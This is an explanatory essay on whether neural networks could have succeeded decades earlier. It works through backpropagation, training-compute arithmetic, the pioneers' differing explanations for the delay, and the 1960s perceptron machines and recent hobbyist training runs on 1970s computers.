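# Whether neural networks could have succeeded decades earlier than they did

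## What happened to neural networks, and what would "earlier" mean?

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple connected units. It learns the strengths of the connections, called weights, from examples. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a mathematical version in 1943, and by the late 1950s researchers were building machines that learned. By the mid-1980s they knew how to train networks with several layers. Most of the field lost interest in neural networks twice before they took over artificial intelligence after 2012. People still disagree about whether it had to take that long, and much of the disagreement is about what the question means.

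### How a network learns

Each unit multiplies the outputs of the units below it by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. If this function were linear, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. The usual choice today is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Units between the input and output are called hidden units, and a deep network has several layers of them.

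LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of the field, use dogs as an example to explain the purpose of hidden layers. Two photographs of a Samoyed in different poses can have very little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose look much alike. A network that goes straight from pixels to an answer can't group the two Samoyeds together and separate them from the wolf. Hidden layers make this easy by building up features (edges, then arrangements of edges, then parts of objects) that the network can use to tell the animals apart.

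Hidden units are hard to train because the training examples specify only what the output should be. Backpropagation works backward from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error.

The smallest possible case has one input, one hidden unit, one output unit and two weights. The input is 1 and the output should be 2. The first weight is 0.5 and the second is 2, so the hidden unit outputs 0.5 and the output unit gives 1. (All the sums are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing.) The error, measured as half the squared difference, is ½ × (1 − 2)² = 0.5. The next step is to work backwards from this error.

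1. Raising the output changes the error at a rate of 1 − 2 = −1. A higher output means less error.
2. The second weight acts on the output through the hidden unit's value of 0.5, so its rate is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5.
3. The hidden unit acts on the output through the second weight, so its rate is −1 × 2 = −2.
4. The first weight acts on the hidden unit through the input of 1, so its rate is −2 × 1 = −2.

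Each weight moves by a tenth of its rate, in the opposite direction. The first weight goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and the second from 2 to 2.05. The output becomes 1.435, and the error drops from 0.5 to about 0.16. Step 3 is the important one because it gives a direction of improvement for a unit that had no target of its own. The multiplication in that step is the chain rule from school calculus, and it repeats when there are more layers.

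*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) popularised back-propagation with small demonstrations. In one, a network with six inputs and two hidden units learned to tell whether a row of six on-off values was symmetrical about its middle, which no network without hidden units can do. Training took 1,425 passes through all 64 possible rows.

The later history involves three more elaborate designs. A convolutional network, used for images, applies the same small learned filters at every position, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner detects it everywhere. An LSTM (long short-term memory), introduced in 1997, reads a sequence step by step. Earlier step-by-step networks trained badly because the error signal grew or shrank at every step on its way back. The LSTM instead has memory cells that copy their value forward until a learned gate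 clears them. It was the usual choice for text before 2017. In a transformer, the basis of today's language models, every position in a text draws directly on every other. *Deep Learning for AI*, by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, describes the mechanism. Each position computes how well it matches each of the others, scales the matches to sum to one, and takes a mixture of the others' contents in those proportions.

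### The dates

- 1958: Frank Rosenblatt publishes the perceptron, a network with one layer of learned weights.
- Around 1970: interest collapses. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publish their critical book *Perceptrons* in 1969, and the field turns to symbolic AI, which writes knowledge and reasoning as explicit rules and symbols.
- 1986: Rumelhart and colleagues popularise backpropagation.
- From the mid-1990s: neural networks lose favour again, and many researchers move to other learning methods.
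- 2012: AlexNet, a convolutional network from the University of Toronto, wins the ImageNet contest in naming the objects in photographs.
- 2017: researchers at Google publish the transformer.
- 2018: OpenAI releases GPT, a transformer that learned from a large body of text by predicting the next word.

Neural networks' decline and return were both more gradual than the list suggests. Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, quotes the computer scientist Nils Nilsson on his 1961 job interview at the Stanford Research Institute, where a researcher warned him that work on neural networks was "premature" and could hurt his reputation. This was eight years before the book often blamed for the decline. According to LeCun and colleagues, interest picked up again around 2006, when a group of researchers found a way to prepare the layers of a deep network one at a time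 on unlabelled data. Graphics chips (GPUs) then made training 10 or 20 times faster. Below, "the revival" means the whole period from 2006 to 2012.

### The recipe and its price

The approach that eventually succeeded was to train a network with many layers by backpropagation, using a very large number of examples and a very large amount of computing. Bengio and colleagues, who won the Turing Award for their part in this, still call it "very surprising" that something so simple works so well. Little of it was new in 2012. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a network that Yann LeCun described in 1998 for reading documents had seven layers and 60,000 parameters (learned numbers, nearly all of them weights). AlexNet, the 2012 network, had eight layers and 60 million.

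To ask whether an older machine could have run the recipe, one needs a unit of work. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of them a machine does per second. The training compute of a network is the total FLOP spent to train it, and a rule of thumb gives it to good accuracy. On the way forward, each weight costs one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP per example. The way back costs about twice as much, because every layer needs two sets of rates: one for its weights and one for the units below, as in steps 2 and 3 above. That makes 6:

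training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × examples

An example that the network sees ten times counts ten times. For text, the examples are tokens (words or pieces of words), and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses the rule in that form. The symmetry network of 1986 had 17 parameters, counting the constant that each unit adds to its sum, so its training took 6 × 17 × 64 × 1,425, or about 9 million FLOP. A computer running at a million FLOP/s would finish in nine seconds. *Estimation*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the training of the 2017 transformer at about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, more than 700 billion times as much. A machine sustaining 10¹² FLOP/s would need 81 days.

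Sustained speed is lower than the peak speed that manufacturers quote. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50% of the peak, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* attributes much of the loss to chips waiting for data from memory. The rule also holds only for dense networks, which use each weight once per example. A convolutional filter reuses its weights across an image, so one has to count connections instead of parameters. A 5-by-5 filter applied at 576 positions has 25 parameters and 14,400 connections, so putting parameters into the formula gives a compute estimate 576 times too low for that filter. The error for a whole convolutional network is usually much smaller, because such networks also contain dense layers, which hold many of the parameters and use each one once per example.

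### Four meanings of "succeed"

If success means a working demonstration, deep networks had it by 1986. Besides the symmetry detector, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on 100 of the 104 facts from two family trees, and it got the remaining four right. Four questions is a small test, but the network had clearly learned to represent generations and branches of the family, which nobody had labelled. By this definition, "earlier" has to mean the 1970s or before.

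A useful product followed about a decade later. In the 1990s, banks began using LeCun's convolutional networks to read cheques. LeCun and colleagues report that by the end of the decade the system was reading over 10% of all cheques in the United States. During the same period, the research field was turning away from neural networks. Anyone who dates the success of neural networks to 2012 needs a reason to exclude this system.

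The first time a neural network got the best result on a contested benchmark is harder to date. Bengio and colleagues credit two graduate students who, in 2009, slightly beat the best existing systems on TIMIT, a standard speech test. Earlier networks running on special hardware had matched the state of the art in speech but not beaten it. In vision the usual date is 2012, when AlexNet reached 85% on ImageNet, 10 percentage points better than the previous year's winner. The polemical *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* objects that convolutional networks running on GPUs had already won a traffic-sign contest in 2011, doing twice as well as humans and three times as well as the nearest rival program. It seems right on this narrow point, but only the 2012 result changed what most vision researchers worked on.

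Most people have dominance of the field in mind, and it arrived one subfield at a time. Vision researchers dropped their hand-built methods soon after AlexNet. Language researchers followed, and the transformer completed the change there. Of the four meanings, this one depends most on people's opinions, since a method can deserve to dominate years before it does.

Someone who claims that neural networks could have succeeded ten years sooner might mean a symmetry detector in 1976 or an AlexNet in 2002. The symmetry detector takes seconds on a slow machine, while AlexNet needs a powerful computer and about a million labelled photographs.

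### Could it have run, and could anyone have found it?

The feasibility question is whether the machines and data of a given year could have run the modern recipe if someone had supplied it. The discovery question is whether people of that year, knowing only what they knew, could have found the recipe and recognised its worth. Feasibility is mostly a matter of arithmetic, while discovery is a historical question and much harder to settle.

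Researchers could have enough hardware for a task without knowing how to train the network. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford built two-layer networks in the 1960s with up to 1,000 weights, more than enough for the symmetry task. Widrow later recalled, in an interview that Liu quotes, that the group badly wanted to train both layers but never found a way. Their units switched sharply between two values, whereas backpropagation needs a function with a usable slope.

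Discovering a method also takes more computing than using it. Liu sums this up as "the idea follows the compute" and points to the transformer, whose inventors reached their design by fast trial and error, adding and removing components. Estimates of training compute cover only the final run. If that run would have taken a month on the best machine of its day, a team that had to try forty variants to find the method would have needed more than three years, with no guarantee of success.

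A researcher could see that neural networks needed more computing power and still greatly underestimate how much. Jeff Dean, later head of research at Google, wrote an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks on many processors at once. He was convinced that using 64 processors instead of one would let networks take on more interesting problems. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (Dean 2022), he puts the real requirement at about a million times the computing power of 1990, which is more than 10,000 times the increase he had thought would be enough.

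Most disagreement about the delay comes from mixing the two questions, and often two meanings of success as well. A comment thread under Liu's essay *The Perceptron Controversy* shows this. One commenter calculates that TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, took about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP to train, and that 1960s magnetic-core circuits updating 10,000 weights 10,000 times a second could have done it in about a day. (Two days is more accurate. The commenter's other estimate, based on the price of computing in 1970, is internally inconsistent, since the run would take half an hour at the price given.) A computer engineer replies that such programs "are not useful applications" and that small conventional programs made far better use of expensive silicon. This doesn't refute the calculation, which is about whether a demonstration was feasible, not whether anyone at the time had reason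 to pay for it.

### Three suspects, and what would convict them

The proposed explanations for the delay are missing ideas, too little computing power and data, and hostile opinion accompanied by limited funding.

The best test of whether neural networks lacked ideas is to add modern tricks to an old network, train it on its original task and data, and see how much it improves. The ReLU, a one-line function, is a good candidate. Bengio and colleagues recall being surprised that it made deep networks easy to train without the layer-by-layer pretraining of 2006. Missing ideas were the obstacle if such tricks make an old network work at its old size, but not if the network does just as well without them once it is made bigger.

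The case for computing and data rests on the arithmetic above and on experiments in which one method fails when small and works when large. AlexNet is a messy example, because the size, the data and several of the techniques all changed together. Understanding AI treats it roughly as such an experiment, arguing that LeCun could not have trained so large a network in the early 1990s because he lacked both the chips and the images. Kaplan and colleagues ran cleaner comparisons on language models. They found that the error falls smoothly as computing grows, with no threshold, and that the exact shape of the network hardly matters. By their formula, a thousandfold cut in computing raises the error measure by about 41%. The resulting model is much worse but still works to a degree, so anyone who claims the computers were too slow needs to say what they were too slow for.

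Opinion is the easiest of the three to document, but it is the hardest to prove responsible for the delay. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, write that the symbolic camp long "mocked and ostracized" neural networks. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical sociology of neural network research*, describes a controversy that was settled against the networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. In a later article, Olazaran argues that the official verdict owed much to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own way of allocating resources. These accounts establish hostility, but the critics may have been right. Stronger evidence would be a case where the method worked, the machine was affordable, and researchers still could not get funding or a hearing.

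LeCun and colleagues recall that in the late 1990s, people commonly thought training would get stuck in poor solutions that no small change could improve. Rumelhart and colleagues had reported in 1986 that this very rarely happened, and that adding a few connections fixed it when it did. Their finding had been in print for a decade, but it came from toy problems, so a sceptic could reasonably question whether it would hold for real ones.

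The possible causes also affected one another. A shortage of labelled photographs limited what a network could have learned in 2005, but nobody had collected them partly because researchers doubted the value of data. Fei-Fei Li, who led the making of ImageNet, said of the years before it that "people did not believe in data".

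## Why do the pioneers say it took so long?

The people who built modern neural networks have often explained the delay, mostly in lectures and interviews they gave after the method had succeeded. Between them, they blame all three suspected causes. Their accounts also conflict, sometimes even when they come from the same person.

### Hinton's list

Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 backpropagation paper and supervised the students behind AlexNet, has a list of four things that were wrong. The University of Waterloo reproduces it in a set of lecture slides:

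1. The labelled data sets were thousands of times too small.
2. The computers were millions of times too slow.
3. Researchers chose the starting weights "in a stupid way".
4. They used the wrong nonlinear function in the units.

The first two reasons are about data and computing, and the last two are missing ideas. Both ideas concern the error signal. Backpropagation multiplies this signal at every layer by the weights and by the slope of each unit's activation function. If each layer halves the signal, less than a thousandth of it remains after ten layers, and the lowest layers barely learn.

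Hinton's estimates have changed. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a 2012 lecture for his online course, he said that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. These figures probably differ from those in the slides that Negruseri (2016) passed on in *Why didn't neural networks work back in 1986* partly because the lecture is about the 1990s and the slides are about the 1980s. Hinton's own machines became about 100 times faster between 1986 and 1993. That leaves a factor of ten in the estimates of computer speed, which the growth of networks after 2012 would easily explain.

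These figures are rough, but other people who needed faster computers remember similar ones. Jeff Dean estimated that neural networks needed a million times the computing power of 1990. One of the people behind Thinking Machines, a company that built highly parallel computers in the 1980s, told Web of Stories that its machine was thousands of times too slow for neural networks. That machine was a supercomputer and Hinton had a workstation, so the two estimates are compatible.

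Hinton has also ranked the causes. In his lecture for the 2018 Turing Award, *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, he called the technical advances his group's bread and butter but thought the increase in computing power was decisive. He went further in February 2026 on *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field. He told Mitchell that the backpropagation group of 1986 thought it had solved everything, and that it had, except that it lacked data and computing power and didn't realise this was the main problem. He counted the better units among the "other little problems", though he added that somebody had to invent the transformer to make the method really efficient.

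This account favours Hinton, since it implies that the method he popularised in 1986 was right all along. But it also gives much of the credit to others. In the Turing lecture, he credited the people who collected the big data sets, such as Fei-Fei Li, and the people who made computers fast.

Hinton says people missed the main problem because they had other explanations and didn't check them. The most popular was the old worry that training gets stuck in poor solutions, or local optima. In an interview with Galanos (2024) for a history of AI at the University of Edinburgh, he described the test that people skipped. It involves taking a network that has stopped improving and looking at the curvature of the error in all directions, to see whether the network is at the bottom of a hollow or on a plateau or saddle, where it may still have a way down. Hinton calls the worry about local optima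 a myth that survived in symbolic AI. That seems a bit unfair to symbolic AI, because neural network researchers could have run the test too.

Knowing the real problem might not have helped much either. In the same interview, Hinton discussed a dispute in the early 1970s between James Lighthill, whose report to the British government badly damaged AI research there, and John McCarthy, a founder of symbolic AI. He thinks both men assumed that computers might become 100 or even 1,000 times faster, but not a million times. A researcher who learned in 1973 that neural networks needed a millionfold speedup would reasonably have concluded that it would never come.

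### LeCun's complaint

Yann LeCun attributes much more of the delay to people's opinions of neural networks. After he, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won the Turing Award, he said in a joint interview with the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that he was surprised by how late the revolution came. He said people abandoned neural networks between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s despite evidence that they worked.

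LeCun gave his reasons when Mitchell interviewed him in March 2026. Two rival approaches with better theory took over machine learning. One was Bayesian networks, which represent how probabilities depend on one another. The other was kernel methods, especially the support vector machine, which compares each new case with stored examples and learns only a single layer of weights. LeCun thinks it was "completely wrong methodologically" to prefer a method because it can be analysed when another works better. He says neural networks were mocked, and that he and his allies adopted the name "deep learning" partly to escape the mockery. Like Hinton, he also remembers conferences rejecting papers. When Mitchell suggested that social forces drive such swings in the short term, LeCun agreed that "a lot of it is social".

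In 2012, Hinton was more favorable to the competing methods. He said in *The ups and downs of back propagation* that support vector machines worked well, needed less expertise and gave repeatable results, while ordinary networks with several hidden layers did nothing impressive outside toy examples. He made one exception, for LeCun's convolutional networks. So both men can be right about the networks they knew best. In 1998, someone outside LeCun's laboratory would mostly have encountered the ordinary networks that Hinton found disappointing.

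Part of the reason was a lack of software. LeCun told Mitchell that in the 1980s researchers had to program everything from scratch. He and a student, Léon Bottou, spent about six months on a neural network simulator. LeCun finished it as a postdoc in Toronto, where he spent so much time programming that Hinton thought he was doing nothing. Other groups had no such program to download. LeCun arrived at Bell Labs in October 1988 with working code, got a bigger computer and about 5,000 handwritten digits to train on, and within two months had beaten everyone else's results on that data.

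LeCun left the field too, which is awkward for his account. When AT&T split up in 1996, the engineers who had turned his cheque reader into a product went to one company and he stayed with another. The patents on convolutional networks went to a third, where, he says, nobody knew what a convolutional network was. He became head of a department, decided that it would stop working on neural networks, and spent about five years on compressing scanned documents. He returned to neural networks in 2002. He says the community had already lost interest by then. Still, the break-up took one of the method's best advocates out of the field for half of the lost decade, and it doesn't fit any of the three suspected causes very well.

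Hinton's evidence about hostile opinion is mostly from the 1970s. He told Galanos that almost everyone in Edinburgh thought neural networks were a waste of time, including his supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had just given them up. Hinton kept promising to switch to symbolic AI if he had no success in six months, then asking for another six. He now believes he survived as a student only because his father, like Longuet-Higgins, was a Fellow of the Royal Society. If that's true, the number of people working on the problem depended on chance connections like this one. But a friendlier department would still have left him with two technical problems. About 40 researchers shared a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, and he had no way to train hidden units.

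### Was an idea missing?

From 2006 to 2011 the standard way to train a deep network was to pretrain it, one layer at a time, on data without labels. Hinton (2024), in *Boltzmann Machines*, his Nobel lecture, explained the procedure:

1. The input units take on the values of a real example, and each hidden unit switches on or off in response.
2. The hidden units drive the input units in turn, which produces a reconstruction of the example, and the hidden units respond to that.
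3. The weight between two units goes up if they are on together more often with real data than with reconstructions, and down if it's the other way round.
4. When the layer has learned, its hidden states become the data for the next layer.

The researcher then adds an output layer and trains the whole network on labelled data with backpropagation. LeCun recalled to Mitchell that he, Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Ng were all "obsessed" with learning from unlabelled data, because they thought very deep networks needed it. It turned out to be unnecessary, because backpropagation could train the whole network from the start with ReLUs, proper normalisation (which keeps the signals in each layer at a similar scale) and a few tricks. This is probably the most credible thing any of the witnesses says, because it amounts to admitting that the leaders of the revival spent years on a detour.

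Hinton accepts that nobody pretrains networks this way any more, but he doesn't consider the method a waste. In his Nobel lecture he compared it to an enzyme, because it helped researchers go from believing that deep networks would never work to seeing that they could, and was no longer needed afterwards. The history partly supports him. His students used pretraining in the speech system that beat the established methods in 2009, and that system led speech groups at large companies to change their approach. Pretraining also reduced the need for labelled images, so it was more useful before ImageNet than after. But Hinton's comparison implies that researchers around 2006 lacked confidence, which is a different explanation from computers being a million times too slow.

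Hinton has given two different main reasons for the delay. In a May 2019 interview that New Savanna (2019) quotes, he said the big disappointment of the 1980s was that "you couldn't train" networks with many hidden layers, and the turning point was the method he found in about 2005. In the Turing lecture, he gave computing power as the main reason.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-inventor of the LSTM, wrote the polemical critique that objected to dating the breakthrough in vision to 2012. He argues that the essential ideas were decades old, with working deep networks by 1965 and modern backpropagation by 1970, but that they succeeded only once computing became cheap. He has an obvious stake in these early dates, which shift credit away from the three Turing winners. But Hinton, who agrees with him on little else, now gives much the same explanation for the delay.

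Bengio makes the best case that new ideas were needed. He told Communications of the ACM that as a doctoral student he struggled to get past networks that took in a fixed-length list of numbers and output a category. He and his colleagues did so only in the 2010s, with their work on translation, and he considers modern networks "different in nature" from what people had in mind in the 1980s. Hinton sees continuity between the networks of the two periods. He described his 1986 family-tree network to Mitchell as a tiny language model. It turned words into lists of learned features and used the first two words of a statement to predict the third, much as today's models predict the next word.

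Hinton is talking about what the network learns to do, and Bengio about what it can take in and put out. Bengio's point does more to explain the delay. A network with inputs for exactly two words can't read a sentence of twenty, however fast the computer is. Somebody had to find a design that could, so computing and data can't be the whole explanation, at least for language.

Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students who built AlexNet and later a co-founder of OpenAI, is the pioneer most closely associated with scale. In an interview from about 2023, transcribed by Coconote, he recalled realising what a large, deep network could do with a big enough data set. Hinton supported this account, telling Mitchell that Sutskever saw that backpropagation would win the ImageNet contest, while Hinton himself "didn't really want to work on it". According to Hinton, LeCun saw it too but couldn't persuade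 any of his students or postdocs to try. So even with the photographs and graphics chips available, the result depended on which researchers could find someone willing to do the programming.

Sutskever doesn't think scale explains everything, however. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research, and only 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling.

### What they believed before they knew

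The pioneers saw these events firsthand, but they now know that neural networks eventually succeeded. Their views from the time are therefore better evidence than their later recollections, and the two often differ.

Take the first item on Hinton's list, the shortage of labelled data. In slides on the University of Toronto website, from the years when he favoured pretraining, he argued that labels could never be enough. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections to set and lives for about 10⁹ seconds, so it has to fix 100,000 connections per second, and labels can't carry that much information. He made a similar point in a talk at Google that VoiceTube transcribes. On that view, a bigger pile of labelled photographs was the wrong thing to wait for. AlexNet then won with a bigger pile of labelled photographs. (The older argument has done better in language, where models learn mostly from text that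 nobody has labelled.)

Hinton was also slow to believe in backpropagation. He said in the 2012 lecture that he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams worked it out in 1981, tried it on one problem, got poor results and dropped it. He went back to it in 1985 and found it worked pretty well. Shortly before the books that made the approach famous came out in 1986, he took his name off them, because he had decided that backpropagation was "a silly idea" and that the Boltzmann machine, which he had invented with Terrence Sejnowski, was the future. He told Mitchell that this was a mistake. It is hard to blame hardware or hostile critics for the four years from 1981 to 1985, since the inventors had put the method aside.

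Hinton also recalled in 2026 that the family-tree network had 104 training examples and eight test examples, but the 1986 paper gives 100 and four. The discrepancy is unimportant in itself, but it's a reason not to rely on the exact multiples in his list.

The best evidence of what people thought at the time may be a bet from 1995, which Hinton showed in *The ups and downs of back propagation*. Larry Jackel, who ran LeCun's group at Bell Labs, bet that by 2000 there would be a theory of why big networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large data sets. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, bet against him, and also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Both men lost their bets. They worked in the laboratory with the world's most successful neural networks, and the question they chose to bet on was about theory. Neither man mentioned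 faster computers or the need for more data in his bet.

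## Could multilayer networks have worked in the 1960s and 1970s?

Neural networks had their first real chance in the 1960s, when three American groups were building machines that learned from examples, but none of them found a way to train more than one layer. Two of the groups had already moved on by 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, the book often blamed for ending the research. The computers of the period were fast enough to train small multilayer networks, so slow hardware doesn't explain the failure either.

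### Three machines with one trained layer

Frank Rosenblatt's team at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory built the Mark 1 perceptron in the late 1950s. It had 400 light sensors, 512 intermediate units and eight output units. The wires from the sensors to the intermediate units were random and fixed, so training could change only the connections to the output units. When an output unit stayed off but should have come on, the learning rule raised the weights of all its active connections by a fixed amount. When the unit came on but should have stayed off, the rule lowered those weights. Rosenblatt proved that if any weights solve the task, this rule always finds such weights in a finite number of steps.

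Each weight was a potentiometer with its own motor, and the machine filled a room. Rosenblatt travelled around the country looking for engineers who could make something smaller. At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) he found Charles Rosen and Ted Brain, who decided to store the weights in magnetic cores. Their machine, MINOS II, had 6,600 adjustable weights, which according to Olazaran made it the largest network of the period. Its results weren't impressive. In one test the group trained it on 75 slides of military map symbols. After 75 passes through the slides, it was still making about five mistakes per pass when the projector broke.

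Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford used small electroplated resistors. Widrow once took a suitcase-sized machine to Cornell and used it to solve a small problem that gave the much larger perceptron a lot of trouble. He blamed the perceptron's random wiring, which broke up any structure in the image. Rosenblatt kept the wiring because he thought the retina was wired randomly too.

MINOS II and Widrow's larger machines did have a second layer, but it was a fixed majority vote that learned nothing.

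### What the book proved

Exclusive-or (XOR) is the simplest task that a single layer of weights can't do. It has two inputs, and the output should come on when exactly one of them is on. Suppose the weights are a and b, and the output unit comes on when its total input reaches a threshold t.

- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the output should be off, so t must be greater than 0.
- With one input on, the output should be on, so a and b must each be at least t.
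- With both inputs on, the output should be off, so a + b must be less than t.

The second condition makes a + b at least 2t, which is more than t, so the third condition can't hold. Adding one hidden unit solves the problem. It turns on only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a negative weight large enough to keep the output off.

Researchers knew the limits of single-layer networks well before 1969. Olazaran cites a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins that used XOR to illustrate them. Hawkins recommended adding layers, but noted that nobody had a general way to train the intermediate ones.

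Minsky and Papert's theorems covered much larger perceptrons, but limited each intermediate unit to input from a small part of the image, because a perceptron was supposed to combine simple local evidence. They proved that a perceptron can determine whether the number of black points in an image is odd or even only if at least one unit is connected to every point. They also proved that no perceptron limited in this way can reliably determine whether a figure is in one piece.

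Three long horizontal bars, one above another, show why. At each end, a short stroke joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom bar. If the two strokes go to different bars, the figure is in one piece. If they go to the same bar, the remaining bar is loose. No intermediate unit is connected to both ends, so the perceptron can only add up separate evidence from the left, the middle and the right. When both strokes go to the top bar, the bottom bar is loose, so the total has to be below the threshold. Moving either stroke alone to the bottom bar puts the figure in one piece, so each move has to push the total above the threshold. The perceptron then fails for the same reason it fails on XOR, because making both moves pushes the total higher still and it answers "one piece" when the top bar is loose.

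In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with several trained layers. They offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron in this way would be "sterile", and they called it an important research problem to find out whether they were right. Widrow told Olazaran that the theorems were largely irrelevant to the more complicated networks his group had worked on. He was right about the mathematics, but his group had never managed to train those networks.

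David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, objected on different grounds in 1970, writing that people can't do these tasks at a glance either. Nobody can look at a newspaper photograph and say whether it has an odd or even number of dots. This is a good defence of the perceptron as a model of human perception, but it works less well for the perceptron as a useful machine because, as Minsky and Papert pointed out, quite simple programs on ordinary computers could do both tasks.

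### Most researchers had already left

Widrow's group stopped working on neural networks around 1965 or 1966. Its learning rule for a single layer worked well in other applications, first in antennas that adapted to suppress interference and later in modems and telephone echo cancellers. At SRI, the army contract that paid for MINOS II ended in January 1966. "It was getting harder to do a little more each time," Rosen told Olazaran. The SRI group hired one of Minsky's students to teach it LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and went on to build a robot called Shakey. Liu concludes in an essay on the controversy that research stopped because nobody could train more than one layer, and Olazaran's interviews support the same conclusion.

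Rosenblatt kept working until shortly before his death in 1971 on a perceptron called Tobermory, which was meant to see, hear and speak, but he couldn't get the money for it. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research recalled that his agency could offer $40,000 or $50,000. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions, and it backed symbolic AI.

Minsky's influence began well before the book was published. He had been making similar criticisms in print since 1961 and consulted for SRI a couple of times, and the researchers confirmed to Olazaran that the arguments had affected the field long before 1969. Olazaran gives this early influence a lot of weight. He argues that nothing in the criticism was compelling in itself, and that Minsky and Papert won because they had stronger allies. But Widrow, Rosen and their colleague Nils Nilsson all told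 him that they had tried to train a second layer and failed. Widrow said he "tried, and tried, and tried", and he would have had the same problem even if Minsky and Papert had had fewer allies.

### Backpropagation on old computers

These groups could have used backpropagation if someone had given it to them. The IBM 7090, on sale from 1959, ran at roughly 100,000 FLOP/s. The symmetry network of 1986 took about 9 million FLOP to train, so the 7090 would have needed about a minute and a half to train it.

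Hobbyists have since trained neural networks on old computer designs. In *ATTN/11*, dbrll describes two programs. The first, Xortran, is a network written in Fortran IV that learns XOR by backpropagation on the IBM 1130, a small computer from 1965, and on the PDP-11/20 from 1970. The second, released in March 2026, trains a transformer on a PDP-11/34A to reverse a row of eight digits. This is trivial for an ordinary program, but the transformer has to learn that each position should take its digit from the mirror-image position, whatever the digit is.

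The network has 1,216 parameters: 160 to represent the ten digits, 128 for the eight positions, 768 for attention and 160 to produce the output. A normal transformer layer also has a block of ordinary hidden units and a step that keeps the signals at a similar scale, but dbrll left out both because the task doesn't need them. The PDP-11 had no floating-point hardware, so the program uses whole numbers to stand for fractions and looks up exponentials in a table of 256 entries. It doesn't use Adam, a popular modern method that adapts the step size for each weight, because Adam would have tripled the memory needed for the parameters. The program takes up 19.2 of the machine's 32 kilobytes.

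The first version, in Fortran, needed 1,500 training steps at 25 minutes per 100, or about 6.5 hours on the real machine. dbrll guesses that the IBM 1130 might have needed a week. dbrll reports only this estimate, though Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* gives the impression that the IBM trained the transformer too. Setting a separate learning rate by hand for each part of the network cut the number of steps to 600. The final version, in assembly language with whole-number arithmetic, needed 350 steps, each about 16 times faster than in the Fortran version, and finished in 5.5 minutes.

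The network then reversed all ten test sequences correctly. There are 100 million possible sequences, so it can't have just memorised the ones it trained on. Tom's Hardware's *Veteran Windows dev shows off AI running on 47-year-old PDP11* reports that Dave Plummer, a retired Windows developer, has also demonstrated the program on his own PDP-11. A machine that was 47 years old in 2026 dates from about 1979, and the 34A is also from the later 1970s, so these runs are better evidence of what was possible at the end of that decade than in 1970.

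The program ran on an old machine but drew on modern knowledge. dbrll knew that attention suits this task, because Google's transformer software uses the task as a benchmark, and knew which parts of a transformer were safe to remove. The program also uses the usual modern error measure, for which the error signal at the output is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, so training needs no logarithms. dbrll first tested the arithmetic in a modern programming language that can trace every intermediate value, and had help from AI tools with the algorithms.

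In the training log, the network got 22% of the digits right after 50 steps and only 27% after 150, and the reported error was higher at step 150 than at step 50. Accuracy then rose from 40% at step 200 to 98% at step 300. With the slow Fortran version, somebody in the 1970s could have watched a run like this make little progress for hours on a shared computer and reasonably decided that the method didn't work.

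### From eight digits to backgammon

TD-Gammon, the backgammon program from the discussion under Liu's essay, is a more interesting target than the toy problem of reversing digits. Gerald Tesauro of IBM had it learn by playing against itself, and it became nearly as good as the best human players. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, the PDP-11 transformer took 6 × 1,216 × 8 × 350, or about 20 million operations. TD-Gammon took about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP, a million times as much, so a PDP-11/34A working at the same pace would have needed ten years to train it.

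Liu argued that hardware of 1970 could have done it in a day for $10,000, on the assumption that a million FLOP/s cost one dollar. That price is wrong by a very large factor. The fastest computer of 1970 was the CDC 7600, which cost about $5 million and typically ran at about 10 million FLOP/s. A million FLOP/s therefore cost about $500,000. The sum comes out like this:

2 × 10¹³ FLOP ÷ 10⁷ FLOP/s = 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days

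This may be a bit optimistic. The strongest early versions of TD-Gammon had about 16,000 weights and played 1.5 million games of some 50 turns each. Learning from those turns takes about 7 × 10¹² FLOP, but the program also has to evaluate around 20 legal moves before every turn, which adds about 5 × 10¹³. The total would take the CDC 7600 about two months, or less if the program skipped inputs that are zero.

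So someone who could spare a supercomputer for 23 days could have trained a program like TD-Gammon in 1970. If a CDC 7600 lasted five years, those 23 days would have cost about $63,000, excluding staff and electricity. That's more than the Office of Naval Research could typically offer, and it covers only one training run, so any failed attempts would have cost extra.

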